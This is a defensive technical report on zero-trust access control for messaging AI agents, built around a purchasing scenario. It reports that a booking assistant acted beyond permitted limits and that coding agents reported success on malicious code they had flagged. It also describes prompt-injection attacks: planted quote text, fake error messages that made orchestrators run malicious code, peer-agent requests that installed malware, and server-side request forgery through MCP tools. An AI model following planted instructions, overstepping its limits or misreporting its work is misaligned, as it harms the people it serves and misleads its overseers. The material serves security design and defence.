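# Zero-trust communication among AI agents: access control for direct and group messages

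## What zero trust means for agents that exchange messages

Zero trust is a computer security principle under which a system grants access based on the evidence that comes with each request. The system doesn't treat a request as safe just because it comes from inside the company's own network or resembles one it approved earlier. Security engineers developed the principle for employees, laptops and servers. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and can send messages or use tools. Zero trust now has to cover them too, because an agent can leak a secret or trigger a payment simply by sending a message.

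An agent's principal is the person, organization or credential holder on whose authority it acts. Suppose a company that buys parts runs three agents: B for purchasing, F for finance and L for contract review. Two competing suppliers run their own agents, S1 and S2, and a delivery firm runs T. The buyer is the principal of B, F and L, but they should not all have the same access. L needs to read contract terms, for example, but does not need bank details. S1 must never learn S2's price, and a payment takes effect only when two of three designated approvers have agreed to it. The approvers hold their credentials independently, so someone who steals one credential cannot approve a payment alone.

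### Channels and brokers

The six agents communicate over channels. A channel is a named path for messages with a defined set of members and rights. The simplest kind is point-to-point, where one agent sends messages to one other. When B writes to F, the policy only has to specify whether B may send that message to F. Six agents make fifteen pairs, so this approach needs many rules, though each is short. In a many-to-many channel, several agents can all post and read messages. This saves a lot of copying, but it discloses every message to all members. If the buyer put all six agents into one channel, S1 would learn S2's price as soon as S2 quoted it, even without an attacker.

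Agents often communicate through a broker, such as a message queue or a chat server, which receives messages and forwards them to their recipients. The broker's operator can see who writes to whom and when. Unless the agents protect their messages end to end, the operator can also read them, alter them or forge new ones. Messaging Layer Security, the internet standard for encrypted group messaging, prevents most of this, but it does not protect against a member who should never have been in the group.

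### Authentication, authorization and encryption

Authentication establishes who sent a message. Authorization determines whether that sender may do what it asks. Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the content. Products often bundle the three, which makes them easy to confuse, but any one can fail while the other two work.

Suppose B accepts the name in a message header as proof of who sent it. An impostor could write "T" in the header, ask B to send the goods to a different warehouse, and collect them there. Only authentication has failed in this case. The connection is still protected from eavesdropping, and the rule that T may change a delivery address is sensible.

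Suppose S1 proves its identity over an encrypted connection, then asks the buyer, B, for every quote received so far. B knows who is asking, and no outsider can read the reply. But B has no authorization rule limiting which quotes S1 may see, so it sends the whole list, including S2's price.

A system can also fail because it lacks encryption. S2 sends its price to B, which it is allowed to do, with a valid signature. But the message passes through the broker in plain text, and an engineer at S1's firm, a competitor, has access to the broker's log and can read the price there, even though both agents followed the rules.

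### From the perimeter to the single request

For a long time, organizations defended a network perimeter with a firewall, and anyone logged in inside it could reach many machines. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that an attacker who gets past the perimeter can then move unhindered from machine to machine. They trace zero trust to "black core", a US defence strategy that secured individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which from 2004 argued publicly against basing trust on network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Google applied the idea across the company with BeyondCorp, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in 2014. Staff could use internal applications from any network, with a gateway granting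 or refusing access according to the user's identity and the state of the device.

Rose and colleagues define the goal as "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner must regard as compromised. Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its present task needs. Their seven tenets, in plainer words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
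2. All communication gets the same protection, whether it starts inside the company's network or outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest rights that will do the job.
4. Access decisions draw on current facts, such as who is asking, from what software and device, and whether the requester is behaving as usual.
5. The organization monitors the condition of every asset it owns or works with, and trusts none by default.
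6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and recur while it lasts.
7. The organization collects what it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

The definition calls for a decision on each request, while the third tenet grants access by the session and accepts that a check made "sometime recently" may be enough. The difference is usually small for an employee at a laptop. But an agent can read a hostile document between the first and second requests of a session, so an agent's access should be checked on every request.

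A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the path. Suppose B asks the payment service to pay S2. The enforcement point in front of that service holds the request and passes B's verified identity, the action and the amount to the decision point. The policy engine finds only one of the two approvals the rule requires, so it refuses. The administrator then signals the enforcement point to block the request before it reaches the payment service. These components communicate over a control plane, separate from the paths that carry the agents' messages, so B cannot use its right to post in a channel to forge an "approved" message.

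The location of an enforcement point matters as much as the rule it applies. *Zero Trust Architecture* illustrates this with an airport, where passengers are screened once and everyone in the boarding area is then treated as trusted, because the checkpoint can no longer control them. It calls this area an implicit trust zone and advises making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

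### When a language model reads the message

A conventional payment program treats the text of an invoice as data, so if the notes field contains "pay this twice", the program just stores it. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions, its task and the incoming message as one run of text, and nothing in that text enforces which parts the model should obey and which it should only read. Training models to rank instructions by their source helps, but the ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

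Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places text in an agent's input, and the model follows it as an instruction, although the attacker had no right to give one. For example, S1 might submit a genuine quote with a line at the bottom telling B, the purchasing agent, to include the lowest competing offer in its reply. S1 is who it claims to be, it has permission to send quotes to B, and the connection is encrypted end to end. B has permission to read S2's price because it must compare the bids, and to write to S1 because it must negotiate. If B's model follows that line, B sends S2's price to S1 under valid credentials, even though the authentication, the encryption and the rules about who may write to whom all worked as designed.

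The sender need not have written the hostile text, either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of web search bringing injected text into an agent's context. T could be honest and still forward a customs form that someone else had doctored. Authentication would correctly identify T as the sender, but the buyer still wouldn't know who wrote the text.

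The same guidance describes a hypothetical case very similar to B. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a party with high privileges that someone with low privileges has manipulated into acting for them. The problem predates language models, but attackers can now cause it with ordinary prose, which purchasing agents regularly read from strangers.

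An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which deals with the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, has a separate category for significant actions that breach an operator's controls without direction from the operator or an adversary. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes. It reserved them beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which the assistant could not undo. Filtering hostile text would not have prevented this, but a booking system that checked each change against the assistant's actual rights might have.

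Once S1's quote is in B's context (the text the model has in front of it when it chooses its next action), no upstream enforcement point can govern what B does with it. Another enforcement point is needed where B's messages and requests come out, and the decision there should rest on facts that injected prose cannot change, such as the verified sender, the recipient, the origin of the data and the number of valid approvals. This is a reason not to use a language model as the decision point. The six agencies do suggest using a secondary agent to validate new tasks against policy before execution. This extra layer may catch a good deal, but the same trick may work on the secondary agent if it reads the same hostile text.

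### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced on 1 May, is the most concrete official statement on the subject. It advises organizations to align their agent controls with zero trust principles. Developers should give each agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. (The guidance calls such an agent a "distinct principal", but in this report B's principal is still the buyer, even though B has its own identity.) Agents should authenticate every call to one another with mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. Operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, deny access to any agent or key not listed there, and verify identity and authorization for each request at a central policy decision point. The agencies also want fresh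 cryptographic proof for every privileged call, integrity and freshness checks to prevent attackers from altering or replaying messages, and unified logs of all exchanges between agents.

Most of this guidance is sound, but some of it is loosely worded. The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent something. TLS does not ensure this, because both ends of a connection share the keys that protect its traffic, so a record of the exchange cannot prove to a third party which end sent a message. If S2 disputes a price, the buyer needs a signature on the quote itself. The agencies do call for signed commands elsewhere in the guidance. They give no figures for how many attacks their measures stop, describe input controls as a partial mitigation, and warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent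 security "nearly impossible". They also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Collecting quotes might qualify, but paying suppliers would not on any ordinary reading, so a company that lets its agents start payments has gone further than six national cyber agencies currently advise.

NIST has moved more slowly. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, sought public comment on how zero trust principles can apply to agent authorization, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict when it is deployed, and whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. They asked separately how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage after one succeeds, which is a realistic division. Galluzzo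 (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses.

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* draws on those comments to argue that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates them. It criticizes the common shortcuts of lending agents a person's password or giving them long-lived keys that work for whoever holds them. It also warns against relying on human approval, since people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading. For the payment rule, this means that two approvals add little protection if both approvers have stopped reading the requests. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and the series on agent identity continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*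 (2026).

Both NIST documents acknowledge a limit that affects the purchasing example. Rose and colleagues extend their tenets to work with partner organizations, but note that an organization cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders such as customers. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. B, F and L fall within that scope, but S1, S2 and T probably do not, and they have the most obvious reasons to misbehave. The buyer can write some duties into a contract, but it cannot choose the model that S1 runs, inspect its instructions or see who else reads its messages. The only checks it can count on are therefore those it runs itself, on what S1 sends and on what its own agents send back.

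## Whom the design must distrust

A threat model lists the adversaries a system has to withstand and what each of them can do. The purchasing company should plan for five:

- An outsider on the network has no credentials but can reach the connections that messages cross.
- A dishonest broker forwards the agents' messages and abuses that position.
- An impostor poses as an agent the buyer knows.
- A compromised member is a genuine agent with genuine keys that now serves somebody else, because its model followed planted text or because an attacker took over its machine.
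- A competing member forges nothing and breaks no rule, but its principal gains from whatever it learns. S1 is one even on its best behavior, since its job is to win the contract from S2.

The table shows what each could do to the buyer if the control in the last column were missing.

| Adversary | Can read | Can alter | Can request | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Unencrypted quotes and approvals | Unprotected messages in transit, such as the bank details on S2's invoice | Anything a service accepts without authentication | Encrypted connections, and authentication at every service |
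| Dishonest broker | Every message it forwards, and who writes to whom and when | Any of those messages; it can also drop, delay or repeat them | A payment, by forging a message from B to F | End-to-end encryption and signatures, with checks for repeated or missing messages |
| Impostor posing as T | Replies meant for T, such as order contents and warehouse addresses | The delivery address on an order | Whatever T may ask for | A cryptographic identity for each agent, which the recipient verifies |
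| Compromised member, such as B | Everything B may read, including both suppliers' prices | B's own messages, such as its ranking of the bids | Anything B's credentials allow, including a payment request | Least privilege, a check on every action, two approvals for a payment, and quick revocation |
| Competing member, such as S1 | Every message in any channel it belongs to | Only its own offers | S2's price, or hints about it | A separate channel for each supplier, and limits on what B may tell each one |

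Encryption and signatures provide most of the protection against the outsider, the broker and the impostor, though a broker that can't read S2's quote can still hold it back until the bidding closes. They provide very little protection against a compromised or competing member, because the design gives both of them keys.

One party can play several of these roles. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that take an agent's name from an editable field in the message. An attacker who has compromised one agent can make it label its output as coming from a "Security Auditor", and the user then sees the text with the auditor's styling and trust badge. L could impersonate F in the same way. The remedy is to derive the displayed name from the key that signed the message.

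This design still requires the buyer to trust that the policy decision point and the payment service work correctly, and that nobody controls two of the three approvers. If two approvers conspire, the payment goes through and every check passes. Requiring all three to approve would prevent this, but then one absent approver would stop every payment.

### When agents believe each other's reports

The damage from one compromised agent depends on how readily the others trust its messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that spread from agent to agent inside normal output. In one experiment it cites, a doctored image given to one agent subverted more than a million others. The attacker didn't need access to the channels between the agents, so encrypting those channels would not have helped.

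Even honest agents can pass an attack along. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and chooses each step based on the other agents' reports. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether an attacker could exploit those reports. In their threat model, every agent is benign, and the attacker controls only a web page or file that the user asks the system to open. The page or file contains a fake error message stating that the file must run as a program before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent relays this as an ordinary status report. The orchestrator responds as it would to a real error and sends the file to the agent that runs code.

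The experiments covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. All three were tested with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and AutoGen and MetaGPT were also tested with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The malicious code was a short script that would give the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The main attack, which began with a web page, had 60 trials per model in each setup.

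That attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Under one AutoGen setup, GPT-4o mini ran the code every time. The averages may contain errors, because the paper gives 58% for that setup although all four models tested in it scored at least 60%. Results also varied with how the attack reached the agents. A malicious file already on the computer worked in 77% of trials with one AutoGen setup and 3% with MetaGPT. Three older prompt injection templates, tested for comparison, almost never worked.

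GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it outright, and it refused 72% of those requests. In the web attack, it ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials. Disguise may explain part of that gap, since the web attack hid the malicious request behind a fake error. The Gemini results are weaker evidence of misplaced trust, because those models also ran the code in roughly 40% of direct requests.

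One agent's refusal did not protect the rest of the system. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce such code, so the file-browsing agent wrote its own version, with a comment saying not to execute it, and another agent executed it. Similarly, L's refusal to open a supplier's attachment does little to protect the buyer if F will open it instead. The block should come right before the action, so that it applies no matter which agent makes the request.

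### Requests from a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of delivering the same command to an AI agent: as a direct instruction from the user, as hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, and as a request from another agent that had read such a document. The study tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models such as Llama and Qwen. Each agent could run commands on a test computer, and the attack tried to make it install malware. The researchers used six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three runs of each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once.

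By that measure 100% of the models failed when the request came from a peer, and this is the figure that people usually repeat. The detailed results also allow a count by prompt, which is less dramatic:

| | User's instruction | Hidden text in a document | Peer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that ran the malware at least once | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Successes across all models and prompts | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |
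| Claude Opus 4, prompts that worked | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompts that worked | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4, prompts that worked | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B), prompts that worked | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Requests from peer agents made the largest difference for models that were hard to compromise by other means. Llama 4 never ran the malware in response to a direct instruction or a poisoned document, but it did so for a peer under four of six prompts. With DeepSeek-R1, a peer's request worked no more often than a poisoned document and less often than a direct instruction.

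Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other AI agents than to people. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the wording changed along with the sender. The user's instruction and the hidden text both included suspicious language, such as an order in capitals to ignore everything the model knew, while the peer passed on only the bare command. The receiving agent's instructions also stated that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which is close to telling it to obey them. A cleaner test would have a user and a peer send the same bare command to an agent with neutral instructions.

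In a smaller follow-up, the researchers took three of the models and replaced the general command line with a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. The peer attack then failed on all three, because the receiving agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. Attacks through user instructions and poisoned documents still worked by adding a second command after the address. When the tool was a program with an option for launching other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three. Narrow tools therefore help only if they can do no more than their descriptions say.

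### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 cover newer models, though they measure obedience to planted text, not to other agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports results from a large public competition. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they could keep trying, and they got Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the competition's 37 harmful behaviors at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 37.

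The 100% from the peer experiment is also the rate of succeeding at least once, so it shouldn't be compared with a per-attempt rate of 0.5%. Even that low rate is a concern because a supplier can send many messages. At that rate, a supplier that made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, though real attempts are not.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much higher rates in legal work. Over 200 tasks with planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 followed them in 9.5% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT tended either to obey them fully or to abandon the task. Models gave a fake "partner directive" in a case file the same weight as a real one. Attacks on finance tasks, which planted the text in web pages, succeeded only 18% of the time. The researchers attribute this to agents being less inclined to treat a web page as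 an authority. Claude Opus 4.6 usually ignored openly harmful instructions, but its resistance dropped sharply when they looked like an ordinary step in the work.

Messages between cooperating agents nearly always look like ordinary steps in the work, which is a reason to expect some of the weakness to persist. Neither study sent its instructions through a peer, so neither measured how much would persist. It is safer to assume that F's model will do what B asks, so F's side of the system should trust B's message no more than a web page.

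### The flaw that Google, JPMorgan and others fixed

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to data and software. An MCP server is the program that receives an agent's call to a tool and carries it out. The US National Security Agency has warned that adoption of the protocol outpaced its security model, as TechInformed reported in *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

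*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 October that five organizations had each repaired the same type of fault in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five faults, and said that five US federal servers still had open findings.

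A server is vulnerable to server-side request forgery if it fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. For example, S1 could put a link to a "specification sheet" in its quote, and B would ask its document tool to open it. If the link leads to a machine inside the buyer's network, the tool can reach that machine even though S1 can't. On some cloud systems, an internal service of this kind provides credentials.

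Google's case has the best public record. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, Google's toolbox cleaned up user-supplied parameters but failed to control redirects safely, so an acceptable address could forward the server to a forbidden one. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) on 31 July, so this flaw was public two months before the October report. JPMorgan's server had one tool that checked addresses against an approved list before fetching content and another that fetched anything. Mohiuddin is the source for this description and for the account of Weaviate's fix.

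A person who typed the same address into the same tool would get the same result, so the fault does not involve trust between agents. It is listed as CWE-918 in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. An agent adds a way for a stranger to choose the address, by writing text that the agent reads.

The repairs are also conventional. Mohiuddin, under the surname Syed (2026), lists them in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards. Syed advises developers to check the IP address at the moment of connection, since a domain name can point to a harmless address during an earlier check and an internal one afterwards. Servers should also refuse internal addresses and not follow redirects by default. Limits on outgoing traffic enforced by the operating system would contain the damage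 if a check failed.

### Whether this is a new class of attack

The same draft describes a separate problem, protocol pivoting, in which an attacker crosses from one agent protocol to another. In the purchasing example, B follows a planted instruction in S1's quote and calls an internal tool through MCP. B then delegates a task to F through A2A, Google's protocol for passing work between agents. F accepts the task because it trusts B, then deals with an outside service in B's name.

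The buyer needs an address check in the code of B's tool server, so that the server doesn't fetch internal addresses, and stricter rules for what F will do at B's request, so that F refuses that task. Neither repair replaces the other, even if it is done perfectly.

Mohiuddin's May paper, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), presents the cross-protocol attack as "a new attack class". His June draft calls it only a "pattern" and leaves it for further analysis. Others who have studied MCP servers use older terms. *Breaking the Control Plane*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, describes "classic vulnerability classes" that do more damage inside automation run by agents. Its cases include an Atlassian server with more than four million downloads. Akamai found database injection, missing authentication and exposed data in three other servers, and also classed them as common flaws. These researchers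 were not responding to Mohiuddin, and the disagreement is partly due to their studying different problems.

The October fixes are good evidence that the web flaw recurs, but they prove less than Mohiuddin suggests. He had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake, and he wrote that the fixes were when "the May argument stopped being a guess". All five fixes concerned how a server handles addresses, so they are not evidence that agents in production pass authority to one another in the way protocol pivoting requires. The draft's scanner results come from controlled test setups, and Syed claims no validation on production systems.

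Triedman and colleagues faced the same question of novelty a year earlier. They described their attack as both a new class of attack and an instance of the confused deputy problem, which dates from 1988. Both descriptions are defensible, because the attack exploits that mistake by a new route, through several honest agents.

Who has to do the checking matters more to the buyer than the label. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's 28 July revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and their endpoints. A 12-month deprecation policy keeps those changes in place until at least mid-2027.

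## Writing the policy: who may contact whom and who may learn what

An enforcement point can only apply rules that someone has written. These rules have to cover both who may contact whom (may B send F a payment request?) and who may learn what (may T learn what S1 charges?). A list of permitted contacts doesn't control who learns what, because an agent can pass on whatever it has read.

### The access matrix

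*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) set out the standard way to write the contact rules, which is an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing that needs protection. Each cell lists what that party may do to that thing. In Lampson's example, one program may read and write a file, while another may only read it. An agent gets both a row and a column because it sends and receives messages.

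Six agents make 30 directed pairs, because B's right to write to F doesn't give F a right to write to B. A matrix for the purchasing company might look like this, with senders down the side:

| Sender | To B | To F | To L | To S1 | To S2 | To T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | Payment request | Contract for review | Quote request, order | Quote request, order | Delivery order |
| F | Payment status | – | No | No | No | No |
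| L | Contract comments | No | – | No | No | No |
| S1 | Quote, invoice | No | No | – | No | Pickup request |
| S2 | Quote, invoice | No | No | No | – | Pickup request |
| T | Delivery status | No | No | Pickup time | Pickup time | – |

Fourteen cells permit something and sixteen permit nothing. F and L deal only with B, so a supplier can't send planted text directly to the agent that handles payments, although B could still relay it. Six of the cells cover pairs of outside firms, and the buyer can't fully enforce those. It can refuse to carry messages from S1 to S2 on its own broker, but it can't stop the two firms from phoning each other.

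The matrix is useful only if senders can't lie about who they are. In Lampson's model system, the system puts the sender's number at the front of each message, and the sender can't change it. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. Agents at different companies have no common operating system to do this, so they need cryptographic identities.

Most cells in a large matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole matrix. They can store each row with the party that acts, as a capability list, or each column with the thing it protects, as an access control list. The payment service needs its column to check who may pay. If an attacker takes over B, the security team needs B's row to see what the attacker can now do.

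### Roles, attributes and relationships

Zero trust calls for default denial, meaning the decision point refuses any request that no rule allows. This is hard to sustain with a separate rule for each pair of agents. A seventh agent would add 12 cells to the matrix, and a company with 200 agents would have 39,800. A new supplier couldn't send a quote until somebody had filled in its cells, and a busy administrator might grant too much to get work moving. Default denial becomes workable when the rules refer to kinds of agents and facts about them, so that a few rules cover thousands of cells.

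Role-based access control attaches rights to a job. Suppose a new supplier, S3, wants to send B a quote. If the policy lets suppliers send quotes to purchasing agents, S3 can do so once an administrator gives it the supplier role, and nobody has to write a new rule. But roles are imprecise, since every supplier gets the same rights.

Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Suppose B asks for a payment of $40,000 to S2. The rule might require that the bank details match the registered ones and that two of the three approvers have agreed to this amount. A role could establish only that B may request payments in general. The decision depends on accurate facts, so an attacker who can edit the register of bank details can satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose.

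Relationship-based access control grants permissions based on recorded links between particular things. For example, T may change the delivery address on order 118 if it is recorded as the carrier for that order. A rule that gave this right to all carriers would let any of them redirect any order. Google's Zanzibar system stores permissions as links of this kind, as Sharma and Grossman (2026) note in *AC4A* when reviewing earlier models. The links must be kept up to date, because if the buyer moves order 118 to another carrier and nobody deletes the old link, T can still redirect the goods.

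A real policy would probably combine the models. For example, the carrier role could let T write to B, while a link limits T to its own orders.

AC4A is a framework that controls what agents do with tools and web pages. Sharma and Grossman say that current agent systems give all-or-nothing access, so an agent that needs to add one calendar event can usually read and change the whole calendar. AC4A arranges resources in a tree, and each permission allows an action on a resource, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When an agent calls a tool, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain.

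In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read the user's June calendar could not read July or add an event in June. It also couldn't read the user's credit card details until the user allowed it. The buyer could use the same method to let L read a contract's terms but not the bank details. The buyer would have to grant access to the terms alone, because permission on the whole contract would cover everything below it in the tree, including the bank details.

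Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on this booking task and a game of tic-tac-toe, not on an attack benchmark. Their tests show that it can enforce such permissions, but they don't measure how much harm it would prevent. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped to a resource stays visible, which is the opposite of default denial. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and updating these mappings the framework's most significant practical limitation. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to change one meeting could later delete another on the same day.

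Access control doesn't stop an agent from inferring information it isn't allowed to read. In one of their examples, an agent that may read only this week's calendar finds a meeting marked "weekly" and can infer that there will be one next week too.

### Reader sets

The access matrix has the same gap, because no cell can express that B must not tell S1 what S2 charges. That restriction has to stay attached to the information as it passes between agents.

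Let R(m) be the reader set of a message m, meaning the agents permitted to learn its content, and let M(c) be the members of a channel c. The message may enter the channel only if every member is a permitted reader:

M(c) ⊆ R(m)

Agents often summarize or combine messages instead of forwarding them. If an agent derives d from messages m₁ to mₖ, only agents that may read every source may read the result:

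R(d) = R(m₁) ∩ R(m₂) ∩ … ∩ R(mₖ)

Suppose that B, F, L and S1 may read S1's price, and that B, F, L and S2 may read S2's. B writes a summary of both prices. The summary's reader set is {B, F, L}, the agents that may read both, so B may post it in a channel with F and L. B may not post it in a channel that includes S1, even though S1 already knows its own price. T may not read either price, so a channel that includes T can't carry the summary or either price.

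Both rules come from *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997). Labels in that model also record which owner imposed each restriction, and only that owner can relax it. If S1 agrees to let T see its price, S1 adds T to its allowed readers, but T still cannot read the summary until S2 also agrees. A label that stored only the final set {B, F, L} would not show whose consent was missing.

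The idea of labels that follow information already appeared in Bell and LaPadula's 1970s model of military secrecy rules. The model has two main rules. A program may read a file only if its own label is at least as high as the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as its own, so a secret-level program can't copy a secret into a public file. Reader sets work similarly if a smaller set counts as a higher label. Combining two prices raises the label, and the channel rule prevents B from writing the result somewhere lower.

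Bell and LaPadula's model is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets the labels and users cannot waive them. The buyer and its suppliers have no common authority, so the decentralized labels fit better.

Language models make these labels hard to apply precisely. Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* describes Jif, an extension of the Java programming language whose compiler checks most information flows before a program runs. No such check exists for a language model's reply, because any sentence in it may depend on anything in the context, and the safe assumption is that it depends on everything there. Under that assumption, once B has both prices in its context, everything it writes has the reader set {B, F, L}, so it can't even tell T which gate to use. The buyer can avoid this by starting a fresh run of B for the delivery,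 with only the delivery order in its context.

Even perfect tracking would block some necessary messages. B's message telling S1 that it has won the contract depends on both prices, so S1 isn't permitted to read it. Myers and Liskov give a similar example. Bob uses a tax program that relies on its maker's secret database. Only Bob may read his tax data and only the maker may read the database, so nobody may read a result derived from both. The maker solves this by lifting its own restriction on the finished form. Such an approved release is called declassification. S2 could approve one in advance by accepting, as a condition of bidding, that the buyer may announce the winner.

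### Competitors and the Chinese Wall

A fixed reader set is awkward for a firm that serves rivals, because what a reader may safely see next depends on what that reader has already seen. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned a financial-industry rule into a formal model. Under this model, an analyst with inside information about one oil company may not see another oil company's files, but may still advise a bank.

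The model groups each company's files into a dataset and puts the datasets of competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class. People may open a dataset if they haven't opened any other dataset in its class. A new analyst can therefore open any oil company's dataset, but then can't open those of its competitors.

T serves both suppliers, so it could learn how much each one ships and to whom. S1 and S2 belong in the same class. Once T's agent has read S1's pickup schedule, the wall prevents it from reading S2's, so the delivery firm needs a second agent. Brewer and Nash prove that covering every company in a class takes at least as many people as there are companies. The firm could assign agent T1 to S1 and agent T2 to S2. The buyer doesn't compete with either supplier, so both agents may read its delivery addresses.

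T1 could still pass S1's schedule to T2 by copying it into the buyer's file, which T2 reads. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar anyone who can read confidential information in one company's dataset from writing to another's.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objects that under this rule, anyone who has read two companies' files can't write anything. T1 needs S1's schedule and the buyer's address, so it could not record a delivery. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the rule too restrictive and proposed changing it and adding walls as the conflicts change.

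Sandhu solves this by distinguishing a user, who builds up a history, from the programs that run on the user's behalf, each of which has a fixed label. T1 could start a program cleared for S1 and the buyer. This program could write a delivery record labeled with both names, and T2 could not open the record. The program also could not copy S1's schedule into a file labeled for the buyer alone.

The wall must not apply to B, whose job is to compare competing bids. Brewer and Nash allow comparisons when the data hides which company is which, but the buyer has to know whose offer it is accepting. B can read all the bids, but it needs limits on what it sends, which reader sets provide.

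### Long memories and copies of one model

Sandhu's distinction suits agents better than people in one respect, because a new run of an agent can start with an empty context, while an analyst can't forget the first oil company. Long-term memory removes that advantage. If T has one agent that saves notes after each job, it may load S1's schedule while working for S2. The notes therefore need labels too, and a run for S2 should load only notes allowed on S2's side of the wall.

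An agent may also have seen company information elsewhere before it arrives. Sandhu would give users in this position a label that reflects what they have seen. The buyer could require such a label for T, but it would have to trust the delivery firm's account of what T had seen.

T1 and T2 might also be copies of the same model. Identical weights don't carry S1's schedule to S2 unless somebody has trained the model on it, but shared notes would carry it, and so would a supervising agent that reads reports from both copies. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each program that a person runs as a separate party, because that person could then open two rivals' files with two programs. The same reasoning applies to the supervising agent, so the two copies count as separate only if nothing that reads from one can pass information to the other.

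### What a 2026 framework measured

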